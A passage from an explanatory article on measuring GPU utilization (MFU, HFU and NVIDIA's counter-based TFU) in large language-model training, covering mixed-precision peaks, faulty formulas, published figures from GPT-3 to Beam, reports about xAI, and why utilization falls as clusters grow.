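Using the FP8 peak for all of DeepSeek-V3's arithmetic would not be quite right either, since some of it ran in more precise formats. Pedersen and colleagues solve this by calculating an effective peak from the mix of formats in a run. It is the harmonic mean of the individual peaks, weighted by the number of operations in each format:

effective peak = (F₁ + F₂ + F₃) ÷ (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + F₃/P₃)

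Each F is the number of operations in one format, and each P is the chip's peak speed for that format. The fraction divides the total number of operations by the shortest time in which the chip could do them all.

Suppose a Blackwell GPU has to do 500 trillion operations in FP4, 300 trillion in FP8 and 200 trillion in BF16. At the peak rates of 10,000, 5,000 and 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, these take at least 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08 seconds. That is 1,000 trillion operations in 0.19 seconds, an effective peak of about 5,260 trillion FLOP/s. An ordinary average of the peak rates, weighted by number of operations, would give 7,000 trillion FLOP/s, which the chip could not reach with this mix. The average is too high because it weights BF16 by its share of the operations, which is a fifth, rather than its share of the minimum time, which is more than two fifths.

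The effective peak explains why the MFU of the 6,144-GPU run rose when its engineers switched to BF16 for debugging. If the GPU in the example achieves 1,000 trillion FLOP/s, its MFU is 19 percent with the mixed formats. With BF16 alone, the peak falls to 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, so the same speed gives an MFU of 40 percent.

The Tensor Cores are busier in BF16 because they need more cycles for the same multiplications. In the 6,144-GPU run, that extra time did not noticeably slow down training. This suggests that other work or waiting limited the speed, and that training did not benefit from much of the Tensor Core time the shorter formats saved. A higher MFU on this basis does not make a run better, and engineers who compare runs in different formats by MFU alone may choose a slower format over a faster one.

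### Sparsity, clock speeds and chip versions

Peak figures for the same format can also differ, depending on whether they assume sparsity. NVIDIA advertises a BF16 rate of 360,000 trillion FLOP/s for its GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. This figure assumes sparsity, as does the H100's 1,979 trillion. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* uses 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which is NVIDIA's figure divided by 72 and then halved to remove the effect of sparsity.

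Using the wrong clock speed can cause a smaller error. The official H100 peak assumes a clock of 1,830 megahertz (million cycles per second), the Tensor Cores' maximum in the formats used for training. Most of the chip can run at up to 1,980 megahertz, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. Using the higher clock would give a peak of about 1,070 trillion operations per second and lower an MFU of 40 percent to 37 percent. NVIDIA has not published a separate Tensor Core clock for the GB200, but using its general maximum of 2,062 megahertz gives the official peak.

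Different versions of a chip can also have different peaks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s for the Max-Q version of NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, compared with 2,500 trillion for the GB200's GPUs. A run that achieves 900 trillion FLOP/s per chip has an MFU of 40 percent with the lower peak and 36 percent with the higher. Readers therefore can't check an MFU calculation if they know only that the run used Blackwell GPUs.

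An engineer could also divide by the speed the chip can sustain within its power limit. At the average clock speed that Pedersen and colleagues recorded in their test of continuous multiplication, an H100 could deliver at most about 731 trillion FLOP/s. Measured against that rate, a run with 40 percent MFU would score about 55 percent.

The sustained figure gives a better idea of how much further software engineers could improve the run. But it is poor for comparing runs, because the chip's clock speed depends on the workload, the cooling and the power limit. A training run that often waits for data draws less power and may run at a higher clock speed than the test did, so 731 trillion is not a fixed ceiling. The official peak is unrealistic, but it is the same for everyone using the same version of the chip.

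### Measuring utilization with chip counters

When a company runs many kinds of models, someone has to write the correct formula for each design and build it into the training software. Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters and found that only about 20 percent of the workloads reported MFU. They therefore developed an estimate that uses counters in the chips and needs no information about the model. Their paper calls it overall FLOP utilization (OFU), and NVIDIA renamed it Tensor FLOP utilization (TFU) in December 2026.

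Since a chip's speed depends on its operations per cycle and its clock, utilization is the product of two ratios:

utilization = (actual ÷ peak operations per cycle) × (actual ÷ maximum clock speed)

A Tensor Core completes a fixed number of operations in each cycle in which it is fully active. The share of cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active therefore approximates the first ratio, and NVIDIA's chips record that share. Substituting it gives the formula:

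TFU = Tensor Core activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

For example, if an H100's Tensor Cores are active in 55 percent of cycles and its clock runs at 1,500 megahertz, TFU is 0.55 × 1,500/1,830, or 45 percent. The formula does not include the number format because FP8 doubles both the number of operations in an active cycle and the peak, which cancel out. Engineers therefore don't need to work out an effective peak for mixed formats.

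The activity counter gives a true average over the period between readings, up to a maximum of 30 seconds, but the clock reading is a snapshot of a speed that can change several times a second. In tests on a GB200, using clock snapshots made little difference over longer periods. With readings every 30 seconds, the estimate over 50 minutes stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of one based on readings every second, with 95 percent confidence.

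### How well the estimate works

Pedersen and colleagues first tested TFU on 3,500 matrix multiplications, for which they knew the exact number of operations. They chose 500 random sets of matrix sizes for each of seven combinations of chip and number format, three on the H100 and four on the GB200. Each multiplication ran repeatedly for five minutes while they recorded its actual speed and the counter readings.

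TFU was usually too high, with an average error of 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points depending on the chip and format. The main cause was the zeros that pad a matrix's last tiles. The researchers measured this padding with a profiling tool and corrected for it. On the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, this reduced the average error from 1.9 points to 0.06. On the GB200, the corrected estimate remained about one point too low. Across the seven combinations, 95 to 100 percent of the corrected estimates were within two points of the true value.

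These tests show that the derivation is sound for continuous matrix multiplication. Training jobs are messier, and nobody corrects their readings for padding. The researchers therefore also compared TFU with the MFU reported for 608 production jobs on H100s. An internal NVIDIA research group had run these jobs on 8 to 5,888 GPUs over two weeks in August and September 2025.

The averages were almost identical, 25.1 percent for MFU and 25.0 percent for TFU, partly because errors in opposite directions canceled out. For individual jobs, the two measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and their correlation was only 0.53, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. They agreed more closely for large jobs, with an average difference of less than five points in every group of jobs that used 768 or more GPUs.

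The researchers investigated the worst mismatches and found two errors in the formulas for reported MFU. After they removed the 82 affected jobs, the correlation rose to 0.78. Removing cases because two measures disagree tends to raise their correlation, but here the researchers had found specific mistakes in the software. The paper's conclusion that large differences consistently came from wrong formulas seems too strong, because the two errors do not explain the 16.7 percent of remaining jobs in which the measures still differed by more than 10 points.

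The 6,144-GPU run was a cleaner test because all of its jobs trained the same model. Over 711 hours, the moment-to-moment correlation between TFU and reported MFU was 0.72. Averaging over each of the run's 174 jobs raised it to 0.98. The two measures agreed to within one percentage point on average, both in mixed formats and in BF16 alone. TFU therefore works well for comparing jobs on a single model, but the evidence that it works for comparing very different models is weaker.

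### Two faulty formulas

The larger of the two errors affected a group of jobs on 288 GPUs. One job had a reported MFU of 54.27 percent, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but its TFU was only 25.58 percent. The job was training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that shortened each token's list of numbers from 2,048 to 512 before sending it to the experts. The formula counted operations as if the experts worked on all 2,048 numbers, which inflated the total about threefold.

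With a corrected formula, MFU fell to 18.45 percent, still seven percentage points below TFU. That gap is much larger than in the tests with single multiplications, and Pedersen and colleagues do not explain it. Padding may account for some of it, since padding adds proportionally the most work to small matrices and this model's experts were small. Any recomputation would also widen the gap.

The other error affected a hybrid model with 8 billion parameters that combined attention, state-space layers, ordinary feed-forward blocks and mixture-of-experts layers. The software had no formula for hybrids and counted every layer as attention plus a feed-forward block. The reported MFU was 24.51 percent, while TFU was 15.56 percent. After engineers added a formula for each type of layer, the reported MFU for later jobs with a similar design was 17.8 to 18.0 percent, and TFU was 18.5 to 18.7 percent.

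Readers could not have spotted either mistake from the percentage alone. An MFU of 54 percent is high but possible, and 25 percent was the average for these jobs. Outsiders have no access to a developer's chip counters, so they can check a published figure only if the developer also gives the throughput and the model's dimensions.

### A correction that turned MFU into HFU

Pedersen and colleagues describe a third mismatch, from training an image and video model with 8 billion parameters on 256 GB200 GPUs with full recomputation. The software reported an MFU of 26 percent, while TFU was 34 percent. The researchers attributed the gap to a formula that left out the repeated forward pass. When they added it, the reported figure rose to 33 percent.

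However, the formula had been right by the original definition. MFU excludes recomputation, so the run's MFU was 26 percent, and the "corrected" 33 percent is its HFU. NVIDIA's own December 2026 article on TFU gives a formula for MFU that subtracts the repeated operations.

As the example also shows, TFU counts all Tensor Core activity, including recomputation, so it estimates HFU with padding added. NVIDIA describes it as a proxy for MFU, but the two are close only when a run repeats little work and its matrices fit the chip's tiles well.

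TFU therefore has the same weakness as HFU. Korthikanti and colleagues timed two runs of the 530-billion-parameter model, one with full recomputation and one with selective recomputation. Chip counters would probably have shown almost no difference between them, so an engineer who relied on the counters alone would have had no reason to prefer the faster run.

A low TFU does not show what caused it either. When a robotics model trained on 256 H100s had a lower TFU than expected, its developers had to record a detailed timeline of the software's activity to find out why. Someone had left a debugging option on. It made the CPUs run extra checks every time the GPUs exchanged data, and the Tensor Cores sat idle during those checks. TFU rose 2.5-fold after the team turned the option off. Without the counters, the team might not have noticed the problem, but a slow network, small matrices or a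 shortage of training data could have produced the same low reading.

### What a report has to state

The most useful figure to publish alongside MFU is the number of tokens processed per second per chip. It doesn't depend on how operations are counted, and anyone who knows the model's design can use it to recalculate MFU. DeepSeek's hardware paper allows this because it gives the number of GPUs and the tokens processed per day. A rate in FLOP/s per chip is less helpful because it depends on which operations the developer chose to count, so Meta's 380 trillion FLOP/s for long sequences could correspond to two quite different training speeds.

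To make the percentage itself comparable, a report also needs to give:

- the number of active parameters, and whether it includes the input table
- the sequence length, and whether attention is full, causal, limited by document masks or left out
- whether the count excludes recomputation
- the exact version of the chip and the peak in FLOP/s, without sparsity
- the number formats used in training and the format to which the peak applies
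- the period that the figure covers, and whether it includes restarts

The *Beam Model Technical Report* covers nearly all of these points in a few sentences. Few need more than a clause, and a developer has to decide most of them anyway to calculate the percentage.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more thorough solution for benchmarks. Contributors upload a timeline of every operation in a short run, the scripts that started it, and a "workload card". The card lists details such as the model, number format, batch size, sequence length, chips, network and method of dividing the work. The same code then calculates MFU for every entry, so all entries follow the same conventions. If someone finds a mistake in the code, the organizers can recalculate the affected results without repeating the runs.

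Developers are unlikely to publish such detailed records for their largest models, but even one sentence can help a lot. For DeepSeek-V3, it could read: "Each H800 processed 1,540 tokens per second at 250 billion operations per token, counting 37 billion active parameters and causal attention, for an MFU of 38.9 percent against a BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s."

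## What utilization have large training runs reported?

Published utilization figures for training large language models mostly fall between 20 and 56 percent, with no steady rise over time. OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and Reflection AI's Beam in 2026 were both trained at 21 percent of their chips' peak rate. In those six years the peak rate of a chip grew 18-fold, so the useful work each chip did per second grew by about the same factor.

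The table lists the best-known figures. Peak and useful rates are in trillions of FLOP/s, and the peaks are for 16-bit numbers without sparsity. The useful rates for Llama 3 and *Deep Ignorance* are the developers' own figures, and the rest are MFU multiplied by the peak.

| Model | Year | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip | MFU | Useful rate per chip | Who calculated the MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
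| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 125 | 21% | 26 | Google |
| Gopher | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 123 | 32% | 39 | Google |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2022 | 2,240 A100 | 312 | 30% | 94 | Google |
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 275 | 46% | 127 | Google, its developer |
| LLaMA 65B | 2023 | 2,048 A100 | 312 | about 49% | 153 | Outsiders |
| MegaScale test model | 2024 | 12,288 A100 | 312 | 55% | 172 | ByteDance, its developer |
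| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | 989 | 41% | 400 | Meta, its developer |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 989 | 39% | 385 | DeepSeek, its developer |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | 2025 | H100 | 989 | 56% | 558 | Their developers |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 B300 | 2,250 | 21% | 473 | Reflection AI, its developer |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Meta's figure varied from 38 to 43 percent depending on the configuration, and DeepSeek's would be 44 percent if attention were counted in full. The MegaScale figure comes from a performance test, while most of the others come from runs that produced a finished model.

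### From GPT-3 to Llama 3

The four oldest figures come from Google's work on PaLM. Google's researchers calculated those for GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG from what other companies had disclosed. Google then used the comparison to promote its TPU v4 chips, pointing out that "similar models trained on other systems" had achieved 30 to 40 percent.

PaLM's 46 percent is partly due to the model's design. In a standard transformer, the feed-forward block can't start until the attention block has produced its output. PaLM's layers give both blocks the same input, so the chips can run them in parallel and combine some of their matrix multiplications into larger ones. Each step then takes less time for the same number of operations per token, which raises MFU. Google therefore warns that PaLM's figure is not directly comparable with the others. In separate tests, standard designs reached 44 to 56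 percent on 64 to 2,048 of the same chips, but these tests used synthetic text and stopped before the models had finished learning.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the chips, because software was improving quickly. Megatron-Turing NLG trained on 2,240 A100s at 30 percent utilization. In the same year, Korthikanti and colleagues used selective recomputation and sequence parallelism to run a model with the same dimensions on the same number of A100s at 54.2 percent.

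Meta did not report a utilization percentage for LLaMA 65B, but it did report that each GPU processed about 380 tokens per second. Training the model takes about 0.4 trillion floating-point operations per token, including attention, so each GPU ran at roughly 153 trillion FLOP/s, or 49 percent of an A100's peak.

In a 2024 paper, ByteDance reported that its MegaScale training system reached 55.2 percent utilization for a model with 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs, compared with 41.2 percent for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software on the same hardware. The gain came partly from better software and partly from changes to the model, which ByteDance gave parallel blocks like PaLM's and sliding-window attention.

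*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports the highest utilization in the table. Its training runs averaged 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, or 56 percent of the peak. The paper also reports this speed as 70 percent of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s, an estimate of the most that an H100 achieves in practice on matrix multiplication.

### Beam

In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text, covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs.

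The 21 percent figure is for periods when pretraining was running normally. The average over all executed steps was 18 percent, because the run was slower for a while after each restart.

Reflection AI's counting method explains very little of its low figure of 21 percent. The company counts six operations per active parameter and leaves out attention, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts at about 2 percent of the total in pretraining. Including attention would raise the figure to about 21.4 percent. Pretraining needed no recomputation, so the count omits no repeated work. The model's arithmetic was mostly in BF16, the same format as the peak. Counted the same way, DeepSeek-V3 reached 34.6 percent of its chips' BF16 peak, helped by doing much of its work in the faster FP8 format.

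MFU was considerably lower during midtraining, a shorter stage after pretraining that taught Beam to handle long texts. The last column of the table shows the training speed that each percentage implies at 140 billion operations per token.

| Stage | MFU | Implied tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, running normally | 21% | 3,370 |
| Pretraining, average over executed steps | 18% | 2,880 |
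| Midtraining, texts of up to 32,000 tokens | 13.7% | 2,200 |
| Midtraining, texts of up to 512,000 tokens | 7.7% | 1,230 |

The 63 percent drop in tokens per second on the longest texts may overstate the drop in useful arithmetic, because longer texts require extra attention operations. If Reflection AI used the same formula for midtraining, its utilization figure leaves these operations out. If the average token attended to ten times as much text as in pretraining, attention would add about 20 percent to the operation count, raising utilization from 7.7 to 9.3 percent. With a hundred times as much text, utilization would be about 23 percent, higher than in pretraining. The true value depends on document length, since Beam's tokens attend only to their own document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against reading the differences between stages as differences in efficiency before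 checking how each measurement counted tokens.

### Reinforcement learning

Reflection AI's summary of MFU measurements covers pretraining and midtraining but not reinforcement learning, the stage in which Beam practised tasks and learned from the results. This stage used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, more than pretraining did.

MFU is hard to apply to this kind of training. The model has to write attempts at each task, called rollouts, before the software can use them to update the parameters. For every GPU that trained Beam, between 3.9 and 5.4 others generated text, so only 16 to 20 percent of the GPUs were doing the forward and backward passes that MFU counts. If the training GPUs had reached 20 percent MFU, the MFU of the whole deployment would have been 3 to 4 percent, even with every GPU busy.

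Generating text also uses Tensor Cores inefficiently. A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the active parameters from memory. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, or one operation per byte. Keeping an H100's Tensor Cores busy takes about 300 operations per byte, so the chip would have to work on about 300 texts at once. In a mixture-of-experts model the number of texts is higher, because each expert handles only some of them.

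Long texts also took so much memory during Beam's training that the software used full recomputation, so at most three quarters of the operations the GPUs executed could count toward MFU.

### Averages over a whole fleet

Figures for individual models come from carefully tuned runs, but companies use their chips for other work much of the time. In December 2026, NVIDIA reported broader measurements covering 54.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to more than 6,000 GPUs running for a year. Utilization averaged 17.2 percent for general language-model training and reached 30 to 40 percent in the best-tuned runs. NVIDIA expects lower values for reinforcement learning jobs that spend most of their time on rollouts.

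These percentages are TFU, the estimate from chip counters, which includes recomputation and padding, so the corresponding MFU is probably lower still. If every job had used full recomputation, an average TFU of 17.2 percent would correspond to an MFU of about 13 percent.

An earlier review of a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters had a similar result. Training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, which Pedersen and colleagues describe as well below the healthy range. The average covers only the workloads that reported MFU, about a fifth of the total.

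Lack of expertise is unlikely to explain NVIDIA's low averages, since the company designs the chips and writes much of the software used to train models on them. A fleet average includes small experiments, new model designs and debugging sessions, few of which are worth weeks of tuning. A company can therefore easily average 20 percent across its fleet while reaching 40 percent on a flagship run.

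### The reports about xAI

In 2026 several articles claimed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was using only about a tenth of its computing power. The story began with an internal memo by Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* reported in April that Nicolls had called training performance "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it within two months, but the article gave no percentage.

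The Information first reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11 percent in recent weeks, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. xAI had about 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs at the time. A researcher at a rival firm told the publication that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 percent, but that 11 percent was appallingly low.

The claim changed as others repeated it. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (May 1, 2026) calls 40 percent typical at other labs, although the rival researcher had described that level as hard to exceed. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, mistook the 11 percent for the share of chips in use. The headline compares it with 43 to 46 percent for the "fleets" of Meta and Google, but those numbers match the published results for Llama 3 and PaLM, which describe single training runs.

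By June, a lower figure had appeared. The introduction to the Latent Space podcast episode *The Professor of Outputmaxxing* suggested, without giving a source, that xAI "could be running at sub-10% MFU". The guest was Anjney Midha, whose company AMP sells access to pooled computing power. *都在说缺算力，90%的AI芯片却被“浪费”了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributed the sentence to Midha and concluded that 90 percent of the computing power was idle. Its summary extended the claim from xAI to frontier labs in general.

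In the interview, Midha separated the two measures that these articles confuse. One is the share of chips that have a job to run, which should be at least 96 percent by the standard Midha attributes to Google. The other is MFU, which Midha puts at 60 to 70 percent for the best teams today, without naming a run or a chip. No run in the table comes close to 70 percent of the official peak. *Deep Ignorance* reached 70 percent only because it divided by a lower peak.

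The 11 percent is thus an MFU, and it does not mean that 89 percent of xAI's GPUs were idle. Idle chips may still have lowered the figure. The Information introduced it by describing how training comes in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study the results. The May 1 summary also mentions teams that reran finished tests to improve their usage figures. Rerunning a test raises an average over all chips and hours, but not the MFU of a training run.

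If xAI's figure was a fleet-wide average, it could have arisen in many ways. For example, all the GPUs could have trained at 11 percent, or a little over a quarter could have trained at 40 percent while the rest did no work that counts toward utilization. It would then be fairer to compare the figure with NVIDIA's fleet averages of 17 to 20 percent than with Llama 3's 41 percent. Against those averages, xAI's result would be poor but much less extraordinary than the headlines suggest. The published accounts do not specify which chips, hours or kinds of work the memo covered.

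### Is utilization rising?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, looked for a trend in utilization while studying why the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models.

The rise in utilization was small compared with the other causes of growth in computation. Each year, the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69, training time by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. Rising utilization would account for about 7 percent of the growth, and possibly none of it. Epoch AI left utilization out of the analysis because both the sample and the trend were small.

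The runs in the table are consistent with utilization increasing until around 2024. Utilization rose from 21 percent for GPT-3 to about 50 percent for the best A100 runs, as engineers learned to split models across many chips and to recompute less. Later figures range from 21 percent for Beam to 56 percent for *Deep Ignorance*. If utilization had kept growing by a factor of 1.1 a year from PaLM's 46 percent, it would have reached about 67 percent in 2026.

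However, one run does not establish a decline, and the published figures are a biased sample because developers have more reason to publish high utilization than low. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish utilization for their current flagship models, and xAI's figure is known only through a leak, so the runs that use the most computation are largely missing from the record. The researcher who told The Information that 40 percent was hard to exceed was speaking anonymously about competitors, so the remark is only weak evidence about those runs.

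### Is a higher percentage better?

The cost of a training run depends on its MFU, the number of model FLOPs, and the chips' peak rate and price. Developers often make changes that lower MFU but still save money, because they reduce the model FLOPs or raise the peak rate by a larger factor than MFU falls.

A faster chip can lower MFU while speeding up training. Pedersen and colleagues point out that Tensor Cores have sped up much more than the rest of the GPU. Suppose that matrix multiplication takes 60 of the 100 seconds in a group of training steps, and that a new chip doubles the speed of its Tensor Cores but of nothing else. The steps now take 30 + 40 = 70 seconds, so training is 43 percent faster. But because the chip's peak throughput has doubled, an MFU of 40 percent falls to 29 percent. The new chip still makes training cheaper if it costs less than 1.43 times as much per hour.

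Shorter number formats have the same effect when MFU is based on the peak for the format in use. If switching completely from BF16 to FP8 sped up training by 20 percent, an MFU of 40 percent would fall to 24 percent.

Mixture-of-experts models reduce the number of operations instead. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) measured how much utilization they lose, using small models with up to 590 million parameters. Mean MFU fell from 35.7 percent for ordinary models to 22.0 percent for models with 32 experts. In comparisons matched for model size, languages and length of training, the median model with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as an ordinary model. Lower utilization alone would account for a factor of 1.62, which is nearly all of the increase.

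The models with more experts usually learned more. For models with 349 million parameters trained on one language, the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge rose from 26.8 percent with ordinary layers to 28.8 percent with 32 experts. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so both models were weak. The comparison does not show that the experts were worth the extra GPU time, since an ordinary model trained for 1.69 times as many GPU-hours might have improved as much.

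Beam's sparse design needs about 0.14 trillion operations per token, roughly one-eighteenth of the about 2.5 trillion that Llama 3 405B needs. Beam's B300 GPUs have 2.3 times the peak throughput of Llama 3's H100s but ran at half the MFU, so each did only 18 percent more useful arithmetic per second. Together, these differences let each of Beam's GPUs process about 21 times as many tokens per second, with most of the gain coming from the sparse design. If a B300 costs over 18 percent more per hour than an H100, each useful operation cost more in Beam's run than in Llama 3's.

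Tokens per second do not measure the quality of the trained model, and a dense model may learn more from each token. But Reflection AI reports that Beam is competitive with larger models released in 2026, two years after Llama 3, so its low MFU evidently did not prevent it from becoming a strong model. Better training data and methods also contributed, so the sparse design alone does not explain Beam's performance.

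When the model, training method, batch size and chips stay the same, a higher MFU always means faster and cheaper training, because the number of operations, the chips' peak throughput and the price of chip time do not change. Going from 30 to 54 percent, as between the original Megatron-Turing run and the later test, shortens training by almost half. The batch size matters because a larger batch often raises MFU but can make each token less useful for learning.

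Beam's engineers found one such improvement in the normalization code, which occupied so many of each GPU's processing units that the code for exchanging data between chips had to wait. They replaced it with a faster version that left enough units free, which cut the time per step by 10 percent, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Because the number of operations didn't change, this is equivalent to raising MFU from about 19 to 21 percent.

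## Why does utilization fall as more chips are added?

Chips that train a model together exchange data many times in every step, and their Tensor Cores often sit idle during the exchanges. Adding chips usually makes training faster, but it lowers utilization if each chip then spends a larger share of the step waiting. The size of the loss varies widely. Researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University lost more than a third of the speed per chip when they went from 128 to 2,048 GPUs, while Google's engineers saw no clear loss between 64 and 2,048 TPUs.

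### Where the time in a training step goes

For a single chip, a training step consists of:

- arithmetic, including operations such as softmax that MFU does not count
- exposed communication, when the chip has nothing to calculate until data arrives from other chips
- pipeline idle time, when the chip's layers have no text to work on because it is still in another part of the model
- waiting for the slowest chip, when this chip has finished its share and others have not

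MFU is then the product of two factors:

MFU = utilization during arithmetic × share of the step spent on arithmetic

Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds. Each chip spends 9 seconds on arithmetic, at 50 percent of its peak, and 1 second waiting, so MFU is 45 percent. If twice as many chips share the same batch, each has 4.5 seconds of arithmetic to do. Even if the waiting still takes only 1 second, the step takes 5.5 seconds, so MFU falls to 41 percent and training is only 1.8 times as fast on twice as many chips.

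In practice, the waiting time often grows too. Utilization during arithmetic can also fall, because splitting a model over more chips produces smaller matrices, which Tensor Cores process less efficiently.

### Hiding transfers behind arithmetic

GPUs have dedicated circuits for moving data, so a chip can calculate and communicate at the same time. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) defines exposed communication as communication that runs while no computation is running. The rest is hidden behind computation and adds almost nothing to the length of a step.

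A chip can fetch the parameters of the next layer while it works on the current one. If the arithmetic for a layer takes 10 milliseconds and the transfer takes 6, the chip spends 10 milliseconds per layer, the same as with no transfer. If a larger cluster stretches the transfer to 9 milliseconds, the chip still spends 10. But if the transfer takes 15 milliseconds, the chip waits 5 milliseconds on every layer and its utilization falls by a third. A cluster can therefore grow for some time without losing efficiency and then start losing it quickly.

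Some transfers are hard to hide because the next calculation needs their result. In tensor parallelism, each chip computes part of a sum, and the chips must add up the parts before continuing. Mixture-of-experts models have a similar problem because the chips exchange tokens before and after the experts' arithmetic in each layer, in both the forward and backward passes. NVIDIA warns that small delays in this exchange add up over the layers until arithmetic can no longer hide them. These models also do less arithmetic per token, which leaves less time to hide transfers.

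Engineers try to keep such exchanges on the fastest links. The eight H100s in a server share links that are many times faster than the network between servers. If more than eight chips split each matrix, their traffic has to cross the slower network. Fernandez and colleagues found that exposed communication rose substantially at that point. NVIDIA's newer racks connect 72 GPUs with fast links, which lets much larger groups avoid the slower network.

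### Filling and emptying the pipeline

In pipeline parallelism, only the first stage has work when a step begins, and the last stage waits until the text has passed through all the others. Engineers shorten the wait by dividing the batch into micro-batches and feeding them in one after another, so the stages can work on different micro-batches at once.

With 4 stages and 8 micro-batches, each stage works for 8 turns but the whole process takes 11, because the last stage starts three turns late. The idle time is 3/8 of the working time. Engineers can reduce it by interleaving, which gives each stage several separate pieces of the model instead of one continuous block. The turns are then shorter, and the pipeline fills sooner. The general formula is:

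idle time ÷ working time = (PP − 1) ÷ (V × M)

PP is the number of pipeline stages, V is the number of model pieces each stage holds, and M is the number of micro-batches each copy of the model processes per step.

Adding chips can increase idle time in two ways. If the extra chips make the pipeline longer, PP rises. If they run more copies of the model and the total batch stays the same, M falls because each copy gets fewer sequences.

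### Waiting for the slowest chip

The copies of a model have to combine their gradients in every step, so all of them wait for the slowest one. The time lost to waiting grows with the number of chips, even if no individual chip gets less reliable. Suppose each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a noticeable delay in any given step. About 1 percent of steps would then contain a delay on 128 chips, 19 percent on 2,048 chips, and 81 percent on 16,384 chips. A chip that fails outright stops the whole run, but MFU figures for normal steps don't include that lost time.

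A chip can also be slow because it has more work to do. The amount of arithmetic in attention grows with the square of a document's length, so two chips with the same number of tokens can have very different workloads. One document of 32,768 tokens takes eight times as much attention arithmetic as eight documents of 4,096 tokens, so the chip with the shorter documents finishes early and waits for the other.

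Splitting every text equally across all the chips balances the load, but it can make the slices too small. Zhao, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP*, measured the MFU of attention alone for slices of different sizes. MFU was only about 25 percent when they divided 32,000 tokens into slices of 512, and it leveled off once slices exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

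Their method cuts texts into blocks of a fixed size, large enough to keep a GPU busy, and repeatedly assigns the next block to the GPU with the least work. With this method, attention ran at 1.13 to 2.21 times the MFU of earlier methods on up to 256 GPUs. The gain for a whole training run would be smaller, because attention is only part of the arithmetic.

Networks have stragglers too. When each token has to reach several experts, a layer can't finish until the last transfer arrives. For its 2026 benchmark runs, NVIDIA tried to even out the delays of the slowest transfers so that they would finish while the chips were still computing.

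### Weak and strong scaling

Engineers can add chips in two ways. In weak scaling, the work per chip stays constant, so the total work per step grows with the cluster. In strong scaling, the total work per step stays constant, so each chip does less as the cluster grows. Fernandez and colleagues tested both on H100s in the most detailed controlled experiment on the question.

For weak scaling, they trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and gave each GPU two sequences of 4,096 tokens per step. They used fully sharded data parallelism, a common method in which each GPU processes its own text but stores only a slice of the model. Before running a layer, the GPUs must collect its parameters from one another. In the backward pass, they combine the gradients and divide them up. The researchers ran 60 steps in each configuration and averaged the last 50.

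The table compares the runs on 128 and 2,048 GPUs. The power draw and the drop in throughput per GPU are published figures, and the other rows follow from them and the set-up.

| | 128 GPUs | 2,048 GPUs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput per GPU (128 GPUs = 100) | 100 | 63 | −37% |
| Throughput of all GPUs (128 GPUs = 100) | 100 | 1,004 | 10 times |
| Power per GPU | 658 watts | 620 watts | −6% |
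| GPU energy per token (128 GPUs = 100) | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Tokens per batch | 1.05 million | 16.8 million | 16 times |

Sixteen times as many GPUs did only ten times as much work per second. A waiting GPU drew nearly as much power as a busy one, so the energy per token rose by half.

The batch also grew sixteenfold. At 2,048 GPUs, the small model was training on batches as large as those of Llama 3 405B. Beyond a certain size, larger batches make each token less useful for learning, a loss that throughput doesn't measure. A developer therefore can't continue weak scaling indefinitely by enlarging the batch.

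### Why the transfers became slower

In this test, each GPU received about the same amount of data whatever the size of the cluster, because each GPU needed the complete parameters. But NVIDIA's communication software collects the parameters by passing slices around a ring of GPUs, which takes 127 hops with 128 GPUs and 2,047 hops with 2,048. Each hop has a minimum delay, however little data it carries.

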